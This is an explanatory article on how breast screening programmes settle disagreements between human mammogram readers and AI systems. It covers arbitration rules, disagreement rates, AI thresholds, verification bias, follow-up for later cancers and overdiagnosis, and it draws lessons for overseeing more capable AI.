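# How disagreements between clinicians and AI are resolved in cancer screening and pathology, and what this implies for overseeing more capable AI

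## How mammograms are read twice, and where AI enters

Breast screening programmes invite healthy women, mostly in their fifties and sixties, for an X-ray of the breasts (a mammogram) every two or three years, to find cancers before they cause symptoms. In much of Europe, and in Australia and Japan, two readers examine each mammogram before anyone makes a decision, a practice called double reading. In the United States one reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, a British study. Double reading finds more cancer. In the Danish data of *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, the first reader alone caught 63.5 percent of cancers and the full double-reading procedure caught 74.0 percent, with hardly any change in false alarms. But it also doubles the reading work,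 and many countries are short of qualified readers. This shortage is a major reason programmes have begun to give AI some of the reading.

The resulting trials also matter to AI safety researchers who work on scalable oversight, methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on work they cannot reliably judge unaided. In screening, a human and an AI can give separate verdicts on the same mammogram, and the programme already has a formal way to settle disagreements. Later evidence often shows which verdict was right, either from a biopsy or from a cancer that appears a year or two after everyone had passed the mammogram as normal.

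### From the X-ray to the diagnosis

A mammogram normally consists of four images, two of each breast from different angles. A first reader studies them, along with any earlier mammograms the woman has had, and records a verdict. If the reader finds the case suspicious, they flag it, but a flag alone does not bring the woman back for tests. In England the reader may be a radiologist, a breast clinician or a specially trained radiographer, and must read at least 5,000 mammograms a year.

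A second reader then examines the same images, in some places without seeing the first reader's verdict ("blinded") and in others with it on the screen. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) used records of 1.1 million women from 43 English centres. Second readers were blinded at 14 centres and unblinded at 23, and 6 centres used both methods. When the first reader had flagged a case, blinded second readers disagreed 38.6 percent of the time and unblinded ones 33.0 percent. When the first reader had judged it normal, seeing the verdict made almost no difference. Second readers are therefore more likely to agree with a flag they can see, and some disagreements that blinding would have revealed are never examined.

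Cooper and colleagues also found that a slightly higher share of recalled women had cancer when the second reader was blinded to the first reader's verdict (22.1 percent against 20.6 percent). But first readers, who had no earlier verdict to influence them, flagged fewer women in the blinded group too, so differences between the centres probably explain part of the gap.

If the two readers disagree, the case goes to arbitration, also called consensus discussion. A third reader decides alone, or a pair or panel decides together. In the trial that supplied Cooper and colleagues' data, 13 centres used a third reader and 33 used a group. The arbiters uphold or overrule the flag.

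Some centres send only disagreements to arbitration, and a woman whom both readers flag goes straight to the clinic. Others arbitrate every proposed recall, even when both readers agree, to keep the number of recalls down. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, compared five services of Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Three arbitrated only disagreements, which came to between 2.7 and 3.9 percent of mammograms. The two that arbitrated all recalls sent 5.6 and 12.1 percent of mammograms to arbitration. Arbitrating every proposed recall adds work, and it also lets arbiters overrule two readers who agree. Under either rule, a mammogram that both readers pass as normal gets no further review.

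If the flag is upheld, the programme recalls the woman for further tests, such as ultrasound, extra X-ray views or magnetic resonance imaging. Most recalled women do not need a biopsy, in which a doctor removes a tissue sample for laboratory testing. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women in Germany. About a quarter of those recalled had a biopsy, and roughly 60 percent of the biopsies confirmed cancer.

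Everyone else returns to routine screening, but some of these women already have cancer or soon develop it. An interval cancer is diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due, while a next-round cancer is found at the next scheduled screen.

An interval cancer, one diagnosed between screenings, does not necessarily mean that a reader made a mistake. According to the NHS guidance *Breast screening*, updated in 2024, about 3 in every 1,000 women screened in England have an interval cancer. In about 80 percent of these cases, the earlier mammogram shows no visible cancer. In about 7 percent, it shows changes that most readers would have caught. In the rest, the changes are so subtle that most readers would have missed them.

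### The measures, for a thousand women

The usual measures of accuracy are easiest to follow with whole women. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, an analysis of 122,969 screening examinations, supplies rates for one programme that can be scaled to 1,000 women. Each reader flags about 58 of them. The two sets of flags overlap only in part, and 88 cases go to consensus. The arbiters recall 32 women, of whom about 6 have cancer. Another 2 or so receive a diagnosis of interval cancer before their next screen. Leaving next-round cancers aside for the moment, the thousand women divide like this:

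| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 6 | 26 | 32 |
| Not recalled | 2 | 966 | 968 |
| Total | 8 | 992 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the readers flag or, for the programme as a whole, that lead to recall, here 6 of 8, or 75 percent. Specificity is the share of cancer-free women who are not flagged or recalled, here 966 of 992, or about 97 percent. The positive predictive value (PPV) of recall is the share of recalled women who have cancer, here 6 of 32, or 19 percent. The NHS monitors its services using this last figure, which it calls "PPV of referral", according to its *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice*.

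A specificity of 97 percent sounds as though false alarms should be rare, and yet four recalls in five are false alarms. The reason is that the two percentages apply to groups of very different size:

PPV = (sensitivity × women with cancer) ÷ (sensitivity × women with cancer + (1 − specificity) × women without cancer)

With the numbers above, the top line is 0.75 × 8 = 6. The bottom line adds the false alarms, 0.026 × 992, which is about 26. Even if the readers found every cancer, the PPV would rise only to 8 in 34, or 24 percent, because false alarms among the 992 healthy women would still outnumber the 8 cancers.

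The imbalance is worse one step earlier. Suppose a single reader's 58 flags included all 8 cancers. The other 50 would be false alarms, yet the reader would have judged 95 percent of the healthy women correctly. A reader, human or AI, can therefore be very good at the job even when most of its flags are wrong. Programmes need arbitration because so many flags are false alarms, and arbiters who dismiss most of the flags they review may be right to do so.

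Sensitivity depends on which cancers count as having been there to find, so a sensitivity figure is hard to interpret without knowing how long the follow-up was. If only cancers found at the screen counted, the programme in the table would score 6 out of 6, because nobody would know about the other 2. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months and also counted cancers found in the next screening round, because some of these might have been detectable three years before. On that strict count, the Google AI system they tested had a sensitivity of 54 percent and the first human reader 44 percent. When only cancers found at the original screen were counted, the same AI had a sensitivity of 91 percent on the same mammograms.

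An AI system scores each mammogram and flags those that score above a threshold, called the operating point, which someone has to choose. Lowering the threshold finds more cancers but also raises more false alarms, so choosing it partly means deciding how many false alarms among healthy women are acceptable for each extra cancer found.

An AI set to flag as many women as a human reader may flag different women. In a simulation from the analysis of 122,969 examinations, an AI replaced one reader and flagged 58 women per 1,000, the same rate as the average radiologist. Cases sent to consensus rose from 88 to 104 per 1,000, evidently because the AI's flags overlapped less with the remaining reader's than a second human's had.

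### Five roles for an AI

*Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) reviews 13 studies and sorts them by whether the AI replaced a reader, chose which mammograms people should read, or only marked the images. Dividing the AI's uses into five roles is more useful for studying disagreements, because the roles differ in whether anyone records that the human and the AI disagreed.

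The AI can replace one of the two human readers and act as an independent second reader. It works from the images alone, so it never sees the first reader's verdict. If the two disagree, the case goes to arbitration. The programme therefore has a record of both AI-only flags (cases that only the AI marked as suspicious) and human-only flags.

Much of the evidence on this role comes from simulations on old mammograms, which don't show how clinicians would resolve a disagreement with the AI. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* (Sharma, Ng and colleagues, 2023) settled each simulated dispute with the historical arbiter's decision or, where there had been no arbitration, the historical second reader's verdict. So if the AI flagged a mammogram that both human readers had originally cleared, it was automatically overruled, and nobody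 looked at the mammogram again in light of the flag. A few designs in the review by Sossavi and colleagues skip arbitration and recall any woman whom either the reader or the AI has flagged, so the disagreement is recorded but no human rules on it.

A programme can instead keep both humans and add the AI as a reader after them. In Hungary, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023), in *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, had an extra arbiter review the cases that double reading had cleared but the AI had flagged. Human-only flags get no such review, since a recall that the humans have decided on stands whatever the AI's score. In the German study by Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, cases flagged by a human and cases flagged by the AI went to the same consensus conference, and disagreements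 in both directions were recorded.

In triage by risk score, the AI scores each mammogram before anyone reads it, and the score determines how many people read it. In the Swedish MASAI trial, mammograms with the highest score on a ten-level scale went to two readers and all the others went to one (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported that this reduced the number of readings by 44 percent. Because the score is not a verdict, a reader who passes a high-scoring mammogram as normal does not trigger a formal dispute, although researchers can compare the score and the decision afterwards. In other versions of triage, the AI clears the lowest-scoring mammograms without any human reading, so there is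 no human verdict for it to disagree with.

The fourth role is a prompt shown after the human has decided. In the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, a radiologist who passed a mammogram as normal received an alert if the AI rated it highly suspicious. The alert marked the suspect area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077. The alerts record a disagreement only when the AI rates a mammogram as suspicious and the radiologist has called it normal, not the reverse. The same radiologist also makes the first decision on the disagreement, and a rejected alert goes no further unless the other reader has flagged the mammogram.

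Finally, the software can show its marks while the reader examines the mammogram. Sossavi and colleagues describe this role as one in which the "AI casts no vote". The Korean AI-STREAM study, one of the trials in the review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), tested this kind of support in a programme with a single reader. Programmes that use AI this way ordinarily keep no record of disagreement. They store only the reader's verdict, which does not show whether the marks changed the reader's mind or the reader dismissed them.

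Real programmes combine these roles, and MASAI is the most important case. Its readers knew the AI's risk score for every mammogram. For scores of 8 and above, they looked at the mammogram first without the AI's marks and then with them. They were also told to recall women with scores in the top 1 percent, except for obvious false positives, which comes close to giving the AI a vote. Because the trial was randomised, it is strong evidence about the procedure as a whole. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that the AI-supported procedure was not worse by more than the margin set in advance. Sensitivity was higher with AI, at 80.5 percent against 73.8, and specificity was the same. But comparing two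 groups of women cannot show who was right when a particular radiologist and the AI disagreed about a particular mammogram. That requires evidence from programmes that recorded a verdict from each.

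## How often humans and AI disagree, and what sets the rate

A programme that pairs a radiologist with an AI can estimate how many disagreements it will have to settle. It needs to know how often each flags women with cancer, how often each flags women without it, and how common cancer is.

### If the two make their mistakes independently

Start with the women who do not have cancer. Call the share of them that the human flags a, and the share that the AI flags b. The two disagree about a woman if the human flags her and the AI does not, or the other way round. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that among these women a flag from one makes a flag from the other neither more nor less likely. Then:

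disagreement rate = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

For women with cancer, the formula is the same, but a and b are the two sensitivities. The overall rate is the average of the two results, weighted by the number of women in each group.

At the five NHS services that Kelly and colleagues studied, the first human reader had a specificity of 0.952 and the AI 0.943. They therefore wrongly flagged 4.8 and 5.7 percent of cancer-free women, which gives:

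0.048 × 0.943 + 0.057 × 0.952 = 0.0995

So two readers who each judge about 95 percent of healthy women correctly would still disagree on 10 percent of them. For women with cancer, the formula gives a disagreement rate of 0.505, or about half, using the sensitivities from the long follow-up, 0.437 and 0.541. But only 1.7 percent of the women had cancer. Among 1,000 women, the readers would disagree on roughly 98 who are healthy and 9 who have cancer, so arbiters would review about eleven healthy women for every one with cancer.

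### Errors that readers share

Real readers' errors are not independent. The formula above equals a + b minus twice the share of women whom both readers flag, so the more their flags overlap, the less they disagree. Independent false alarms hardly overlap, because each is rare. In the example, both readers would flag 0.3 percent of healthy women, so the 10 percent disagreement rate is close to the highest possible. If the AI also flagged every healthy woman the human flagged, the disagreement rate would drop to 0.9 percent.

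Human readers often raise false alarms about the same women. At the one service in Kelly and colleagues' study where second readers did not see the first verdict, the two readers disagreed on 3.4 percent of women and both flagged another 2.3 percent. Screening found cancer in only 0.8 percent, so both readers must have flagged at least 1.5 percent of women in whom it found none. These figures imply that each reader raised false alarms about roughly 3.2 percent of women. If those false alarms were independent, both readers would wrongly flag the same woman in only 0.1 percent of cases, and they would disagree on about 6.2 percent, nearly twice the actual rate. Neither reader had influenced the other, so the most likely explanation is that people with similar training react to the same harmless features.

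An AI and a human reader tend to flag fewer of the same cases than two human readers do. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, took mammograms of 45,602 women from two London centres, kept the first reader's verdict and replaced the second reader with a Google AI. Twenty-two NHS readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated the cases that each centre's rules would have sent to arbitration. At the centre that arbitrates only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 3.9 to 9.4 percent of cases. The study's counts imply that the two humans both flagged about 750 of that centre's 23,019 women, while the first reader and the AI both flagged only about 360. Some of this gap arose because the second human could see the first reader's verdict. Even so, the rate of disagreement between the first reader and the AI was close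 to what would be expected if their verdicts were statistically independent.

One reason human readers and the AI disagree is that the AI looks only at the current images, whereas human readers compare them with earlier ones. At a woman's first screen there are no earlier images, and human readers flag more often than the AI. In Kelly and colleagues' data, the first reader flagged 11.8 percent of women at first screens and the AI flagged 7.1 percent. At later screens, the AI flagged more women than the human readers did. Flags raised only by humans should therefore be relatively common at first screens, and flags raised only by the AI at later ones.

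Disagreement between humans also depends on the case. In *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026) found that mammogram readers in England agreed less at first screens, when the woman had cancer, and when one or both readers had a high recall rate. They also warn against Cohen's kappa, a common measure that corrects agreement for chance. Two readers who each flag 5 percent of women at random would agree about 90 percent of the time, because both call nearly everyone normal. Kappa counts only agreement beyond that level, so it can change a lot when flags become more or less common, even if the readers get no better or worse.

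### The arbitration rule and the operating point

Published rates vary widely, partly because some centres arbitrate every proposed recall and others only disagreements.

| Setting | Arbitration with two humans | Arbitration with a human and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Warren and colleagues, centre arbitrating disagreements only | 3.9% | 9.4% |
| Warren and colleagues, centre arbitrating every proposed recall | 11.3% | 13.8% |
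| Sharma and colleagues, simulation in Britain and Hungary | 3.3% | 12.3% |

At Warren and colleagues' second centre, the human readers also flagged more cancer-free women (11.2 percent between them, against 6.4 percent at the first centre), presumably because they knew that colleagues would check every flag. The AI behaved much the same at both centres, but it raised arbitrations by 142 percent at the first and only 22 percent at the second, mainly because the human readers were already working differently.

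The AI's operating point has an even larger effect, so a programme determines much of its disagreement rate when it chooses that threshold. When the human wrongly flags 4.8 percent of healthy women, each extra percentage point of healthy women that the AI flags adds about 0.9 points of disagreement. In Western Australia, Marinovich, Lotter and Waddell found that a radiologist and an AI disagreed on 20,120 of 108,970 screens (18 percent), not counting disagreements on screens that arbiters had settled at the time. According to the review by Sossavi and colleagues, the AI would have raised the programme's arbitration rate by 15 percentage points at one threshold and by 5 points at a stricter one. Across the designs in that review that replaced one reader and kept arbitration, the change in the arbitration rate ranged from a fall of 21 percent in a Swedish study to a rise of 305 percent in the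 Australian one.

The disagreement rate also depends on the AI's role in the reading process. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a Danish simulation on 249,402 mammograms, compared three designs that each cut screen reading by about half. The arbitration rate rose by 0.99 percentage points when the AI replaced the first reader and by 1.22 when it replaced the second. It fell by 0.88 points when the AI handled the low-risk and high-risk cases alone and left the rest to two humans.

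Nearly all these figures come from running an AI on old mammograms. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) cautions that such simulations may understate the arbitration burden and that real data on disagreement are scarce. This caution is worth taking seriously because the contrast between the two London centres suggests that how freely readers flag cases depends on what happens to those cases afterwards. First readers may well also change how freely they flag when they know the second reader is an AI.

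### When the threshold goes out of date

A threshold that suits one year's mammograms may not suit later ones. Kelly and colleagues set their AI's threshold using mammograms from 2016, then ran it at two London services in the winter of 2023–24 without letting it affect anyone's care. The AI flagged 11.3 percent of women at one service and 12.3 percent at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8 and 5.3 percent. After about two weeks the researchers raised the threshold. The AI's rate fell to 6.7 percent at the first service but only to 10 percent at the second, where the human rate was 4.7 percent. The researchers had aimed to keep the AI's rate within two percentage points of the first reader's, but the gap at the second service was still about five points.

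The AI still distinguished cancers from healthy breasts as well as before. Its area under the curve, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen healthy case, was 0.98 in both periods. But its scores had shifted relative to the cut-off. The researchers point to newer mammography machines, a different mix of cases and human readers who had begun flagging fewer cases. In the older data, the AI had already flagged 10.9 percent of women imaged on the newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3 percent of those imaged on the older model.

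Two weeks is also too short to learn which flags are right, so the team adjusted the threshold by comparing recall rates. Adjusting it this way keeps the number of disputes manageable but cannot show whether the removed flags were false alarms or early cancers.

Software changes can have the same effect as new hardware. De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, found that an AI's recall rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography equipment, and that each software version needed its own threshold. When the same Scottish service later used a newer version of the AI in live screening, the service froze changes to its machines while the AI was in use. De Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, report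 that the vendor had advised recalibrating first, but time and governance constraints prevented this. The service used thresholds from the earlier data instead, and the AI flagged 14.6 percent of women, compared with 13.0 percent in the retrospective study.

A low flag rate can be a warning too. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied one threshold to 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of machine. The AI flagged 23.5 percent of those from Siemens machines, 22.7 percent from GE and only 5.0 percent from Philips. On the Philips machines, it failed to flag 12 of the 33 cancers that human readers had found. Someone tracking only the number of disagreements might have thought the AI worked best on these machines. Using a separate threshold for each type of machine cut the overall share of mammograms flagged from 18.6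 to 12.7 percent and slightly raised the number of cancers flagged, but the AI still performed poorly on the Philips machines.

### Mammograms that the AI cannot read

The AI gives no result for some women, so there is nothing for clinicians to disagree with. In Warren and colleagues' study, the AI could not process 8.7 percent of cases because the woman had breast implants, the images needed repeating, or there were more or fewer than the standard four images. The figure in the 2026 Scottish study was 10.4 percent. That study also lost the images of 4,992 women, 29 percent of those eligible, to an old coding error that logged staff out after half an hour of inactivity.

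Women whose mammograms the AI cannot read still need two human readers, so a service that adopts AI has to run both systems. Excluding these women does not seem to have distorted the London results, since they resembled the other women in age, ethnicity and screening outcome. But any saving a study reports for readable mammograms will be smaller across a whole programme.

### Reading time saved, arbitration time added

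Replacing the second reader with AI saves one read per woman but adds arbitrations. Both London research teams assumed that one arbitration takes as much reader time as five ordinary reads. On that assumption, a programme saves reader time as long as its arbitration rate rises by less than 20 percentage points, because 0.20 extra arbitrations per woman, at five reads each, use up the one read saved.

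In Kelly and colleagues' simulation, human reads fell from 249,916 to 133,943, including double reading of the cases the AI could not process. Arbitrations rose from 7,740 to 12,408. If each arbitration is counted as five reads, the extra arbitrations offset about a fifth of the reduction in reads, and total reader time fell by 32 percent.

Warren and colleagues report time savings of 36 and 44 percent at their two centres, but these are percentages of the time spent on first and second reads alone. If the total also includes the arbitrations that the centres already held, the savings are 33 and 34 percent. Including the women whose mammograms the AI could not read brings the combined saving to about 31 percent, close to the result from the five services. The Australian case is much less favourable, because a rise of 15 percentage points from a base of about 5 percent would leave a saving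 of only about 11 percent, even if the AI could read every mammogram.

The five-to-one ratio comes from a 2005 study in which an arbitration took 132 seconds on average and a single read took 25. The ratio may be too high for AI-only flags. At the Scottish centre, an ordinary read takes 30 to 60 seconds and an arbitration takes 60 to 120. When de Vries and colleagues timed the extra reviews of AI-only flags, 63 percent took 30 seconds or less. However, these reviews involved two or three people, and using more arbiters reduces the saving in human reads. The study's main design, in which the AI replaced the second reader only when it agreed with the first that a mammogram was normal, would save 31 percent of human reads with one arbiter, 25 percent with two and 19 percent with three.

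Reading hours and arbitration hours are also not interchangeable. Some NHS services let radiographers read mammograms but not arbitrate, and the Scottish centre had senior readers with at least five years' experience review the cases that only the AI flagged. A service can therefore save a third of its total reading time and still need more hours from the few people qualified to arbitrate.

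## How it is established who was right

Only women who are recalled have further tests and biopsies, so when arbiters decide whether to recall a woman, they also determine whether the disputed flag is checked. A flag they dismiss counts as a false alarm unless the woman is later found to have cancer.

Verification bias is the distortion that arises when the readers' verdicts determine which cases get a proper test. In screening, it works against whichever reader the arbiters overrule more often.

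### How a dismissed flag changes the figures

In an invented example, a human reader and an AI are equally good. Each raises 200 flags that the other does not, and 10 women in each group have cancer. The arbiters trust the human more, so they uphold 80 of the human-only flags and only 30 of the AI-only flags. Half of the cancers they dismiss are found during follow-up. Yield per flag is the number of confirmed cancers divided by all flags of that kind, including the dismissed ones.

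| | Human-only flags | AI-only flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 200 | 200 |
| Women who have cancer | 10 | 10 |
| Flags upheld | 80 | 30 |
| Cancers found after recall | 8 | 4 |
| Dismissed cancers that appear during follow-up | 1 | 3 |
| Yield per flag before follow-up | 4% | 2% |
| Yield per flag after follow-up | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| True yield per flag | 5% | 5% |

Before follow-up, the human looks twice as accurate as the AI. Follow-up narrows the gap but does not close it, because more of the cancers the AI flagged are still undiscovered. Arbiters who saw these figures would have reason to trust the AI even less, which would make its record look worse.

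Dividing by recalls instead of flags does not solve the problem. Cancer turned up in 8 of the 80 women recalled on the human's flags (10 percent) and in 4 of the 30 recalled on the AI's (13 percent). The AI now looks better, but only because the arbiters dismissed all but its most convincing flags.

The bias runs in both directions in real data. The Danish study *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* set an AI's threshold so that its specificity matched the first readers'. The first readers flagged more of the cancers found at screening (1,252, compared with the AI's 1,156), while the AI flagged more of the interval cancers (117, compared with the first readers' 39).

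Neither comparison is fair. A cancer counts as screen-detected only if the human procedure led to a recall, which favours the human readers. It counts as an interval cancer only if the human procedure missed it, which favours the AI. Across both groups, the first readers flagged 1,291 cancers and the AI flagged 1,273, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even these totals leave out cancers that only the AI flagged and that did not surface within 24 months.

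### Waiting for cancers to appear

The obvious remedy is to wait and see who is later diagnosed with cancer. Of the 2,001 cancers that Kelly and colleagues counted over 39 months, 876 were found at the original screen, 336 between screens and 789 at the next round. The AI had flagged 25.0 percent of the cancers found between screens and 25.1 percent of those found at the next round. These flags, for about 280 women, would have counted as false alarms if the researchers had considered only the original screen. Including the later diagnoses raises the share of the AI's flags that were followed by a cancer diagnosis from about 11 to about 14 percent.

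Waiting works only if someone records the later cancers and links them to the right mammogram. Interval cancers made up 0.14 percent of cases in the ten years of British and Hungarian records that Sharma and colleagues used, but 0.20 percent in the single year with more complete follow-up, so perhaps three in ten interval cancers were missing from the longer records. Kelly and colleagues also found gaps in local databases and added known interval cancers until each service's data matched its reported rate. They left out women who had no later screen to confirm that they were healthy, which they warn may have removed underserved women who could not attend regularly.

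A Dutch study shows how much the result can depend on how long the women are followed. Suzanne van Winkel and colleagues ran an AI on 42,236 mammograms and followed the women for nearly four and a half years, according to *AI also assesses Dutch mammograms better than radiologists*, a news item from Radboudumc, the hospital that led the work. The original double reading recalled 1,244 women and found 291 cancers. One reader plus the AI, where a flag from either was apparently enough for a recall, would have recalled 2,112 women, including 282 of those whose cancers the original reading found. Judged on the original screen alone, adding the AI would have meant 868 more recalls and 9 fewer cancers found.

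The comparison reverses once follow-up is included. Of the 2,112 women, 67 received a diagnosis later, 29 of them before their next screen. Hall (2025), in *Large Mammography Study Affirms Value of AI in Breast Cancer Detection*, gives a sensitivity of 60.2 percent for one reader plus the AI and 51.7 percent for double reading. One reader plus the AI therefore detected roughly 49 more cancers, or one for every 18 extra recalls.

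Van Winkel told Radboudumc that a tumour often appears later after such a false positive, and that "the AI was right earlier", but "often" overstates the frequency. Of the 1,830 women whom the reader or the AI flagged and who had no screen-detected cancer, 67 (under 4 percent) later received a diagnosis. This is about five times the rate of later cancer among all the women screened, so the flags were informative, but the great majority were still false alarms after more than four years.

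### Whether the AI marked the right place

A cancer diagnosed two years after a mammogram may not have been visible on it, and may not have existed yet. An AI that flags several percent of healthy women will flag some future patients by coincidence. It may also respond to something that is associated with a higher risk of cancer but is not cancer itself. Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) note in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* that clusters of calcifications, small deposits of calcium in the breast, are themselves a risk factor. An AI that flagged such clusters would seem to detect cancers years early, even if a biopsy at the time would have found no cancer.

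Researchers can test for this by comparing the AI's mark with the place where the tumour later appeared. Kelly and colleagues found that the AI had marked the correct breast in 88.0 percent of the interval cancers it flagged and the precise lesion in 58.1 percent. For next-round cancers, the figures were 85.7 and 53.1 percent. So the AI flagged a quarter of the later cancers but precisely located only about one in seven. A mark counted as precise if its overlap with the tumour exceeded a tenth of the area they covered together, which is a fairly lenient standard.

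These figures also give a rough idea of how many flags were coincidence. The AI flagged 5.7 percent of women who stayed free of cancer. If it also flagged 5.7 percent of women whose cancers were not yet detectable, coincidence would explain nearly a fifth of its flags on later interval cancers. The marks on the wrong breast, which made up 12 percent, give a similar estimate. If stray marks land equally often on either side, about another 12 percent were on the correct breast by chance.

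When a cancer was visible at the time of screening, the AI's mark is rarely in the wrong place. Martiniussen and colleagues checked 120 screen-detected cancers that two AI models had both scored very high. Each model had marked the correct place in at least one view for 119 of them.

The location check holds the AI to a stricter standard than human readers. Readers in the NHS services did not digitally mark what they found suspicious, so Kelly and colleagues could not test whether a reader who flagged a later cancer had suspected the right spot. That comparison requires a special test set, such as the one Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025) used in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*. It came from an NHS quality assurance scheme in which 1,258 readers had marked the regions they suspected.

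Moshina, Larsen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms* that a woman recalled because the AI marked the wrong place might still have her real cancer found during further tests. The arbiters would then have done better to uphold the AI's flag, even though the AI was wrong about the image.

### Looking at the old images again

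Experts can also re-examine the original mammogram to judge whether the cancer was visible. Moshina and colleagues did this for 46 interval cancers from a Norwegian programme that used tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that shows the breast in thin slices. Three radiologists reviewed the images without the AI's marks, but they knew where each cancer had later appeared. They found obvious signs in 8 cases and subtle signs, which would not necessarily have justified a recall, in another 10. The signs were non-specific in 9 cases, and nothing warranted a recall in the other 19.

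The AI marked 27 of the 46 images, 16 in the right place and 11 in the wrong one. It correctly marked a cancer with obvious or subtle signs in only 10 cases (22 percent). Arbiters could most plausibly have upheld its flag in these cases. The sample is small, but it shows that far fewer cancers count as "missed" when the AI must have marked the right place and the cancer must have shown at least subtle signs.

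Hindsight is a serious weakness of such reviews, because a faint shadow looks more suspicious to a radiologist who knows a tumour grew there. Moshina and colleagues cite a systematic review in which the share of interval cancers attributed to reader error ranged from 4 to 40 percent, depending on how researchers reviewed the images.

Expert review also relies on what people can see, which is a problem if an AI can detect things that people cannot. Among the 19 cancers where reviewers saw nothing to justify a recall, the AI had correctly marked one, which could easily be luck. But in an earlier study of ordinary mammograms, which Moshina and colleagues also cite, an older version of the same AI had correctly marked 37 such cancers. Reviewers cannot tell whether the AI detected a real sign in these images, because they see none themselves.

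Martiniussen and colleagues studied AI flags that were almost certainly false alarms. They ran two AI models on 130,031 Norwegian mammograms and looked for women who scored in the top 5 percent on both. They kept only those whom both radiologists had passed as normal and whose next two screening rounds were also negative, then drew 120 of their mammograms at random. The women had stayed free of cancer for up to six years, so undiscovered disease is unlikely to explain the scores.

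In about 70 percent of these mammograms, the AI had marked only calcifications. Most were of a faint, shapeless type that is usually benign. None of the marks was on a spiculated mass (a lump with spiky edges), the most common sign in the comparison group of 120 cancers. The AI had therefore marked a real feature in nearly every image, but one that radiologists had good reason to discount.

Part of that reason came from earlier mammograms, which the AI models did not use. The two reviewing radiologists had earlier images for half of the 120 cases and scored 93 percent of these as normal, compared with only 58 percent of the cases without earlier images. In the Norwegian programme, any score above normal sends a case to consensus. So even knowing that every woman was healthy, the two radiologists would have sent 25 of 60 cases to consensus when they could not see whether the feature had changed.

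### When an extra cancer is not a gain

A biopsy can confirm that a flagged area is cancer, but it can't show that finding the cancer helped the woman. Screening sometimes detects a cancer that would never have caused symptoms in her lifetime, which is called overdiagnosis. She then goes through treatment for no benefit. Nobody can tell which individual cancers are overdiagnosed, because doctors treat them and never learn what would have happened without treatment.

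The concern is greatest for in-situ disease, in which abnormal cells have not spread beyond the place where they arose, usually the milk ducts. Only some of these cases would become invasive cancers. In the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, 18.9 percent of the cancers found were in situ. *The Future of Breast Cancer Organized Screening Program Through Artificial Intelligence* gives early results from the Swedish MASAI trial, in which screening found 244 cancers with AI support, 60 of them in situ, and 203 without it, 38 of them in situ. In-situ disease therefore accounted for 22 of the 41 extra cancers. Counting all 41 as successes for the AI probably overstates the benefit.

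The final MASAI results do little to ease this concern. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* gives a sensitivity for in-situ cancer of 90.7 percent with AI and 91.8 percent without. In-situ disease rarely causes symptoms, so a case that screening misses will seldom appear as an interval cancer. The measured sensitivity will therefore be high whether a programme finds many in-situ cancers or few.

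There is better evidence against the idea that the extra cancers AI finds are mostly harmless. In Kelly and colleagues' simulation, AI in place of the second reader found 231 cancers that double reading had missed, and 215 of these were invasive or high-grade in situ. Some invasive cancers grow slowly, so this doesn't rule out overdiagnosis. Interval cancer rates are more persuasive evidence, because most interval cancers are found through symptoms. If finding extra cancers early prevents later illness, interval cancers should become less common, which is why the MASAI trial compared their rates in the two groups.

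### Disputes that nobody arbitrated

All of these checks concern whether the woman had cancer. Studies that run an AI on old mammograms also have to estimate what arbiters would have decided about the cases it flagged. The original arbiters never saw the AI's flags, and a mammogram that both human readers judged normal may not have gone to arbitration. The researchers therefore have to assume a verdict, and their assumption can largely determine the study's result.

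The simulation by Sharma and colleagues, which covered 275,900 mammograms, automatically overruled the AI whenever both humans had originally cleared the case. As a result, only 27 of the 111 interval cancers and 37 of the 177 next-round cancers that the AI flagged counted as detected. A cancer that only the second human had flagged counted as lost if the AI missed it. The simulation thus included all the detections lost by removing a human reader but few of the extra detections the AI could add, and sensitivity at the British centres fell from 86.1 to 83.9 percent.

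For this reason, the researchers are right to call their cancer detection figures a probable lower bound. But the same rule also discarded the AI's false alarms, so the simulated recall rate stayed at 3.8 percent even though the AI wrongly flagged about 10 percent of cancer-free women at the British centres. Real arbiters would probably uphold some of those flags, so the simulation underestimates recalls as well as cancer detection.

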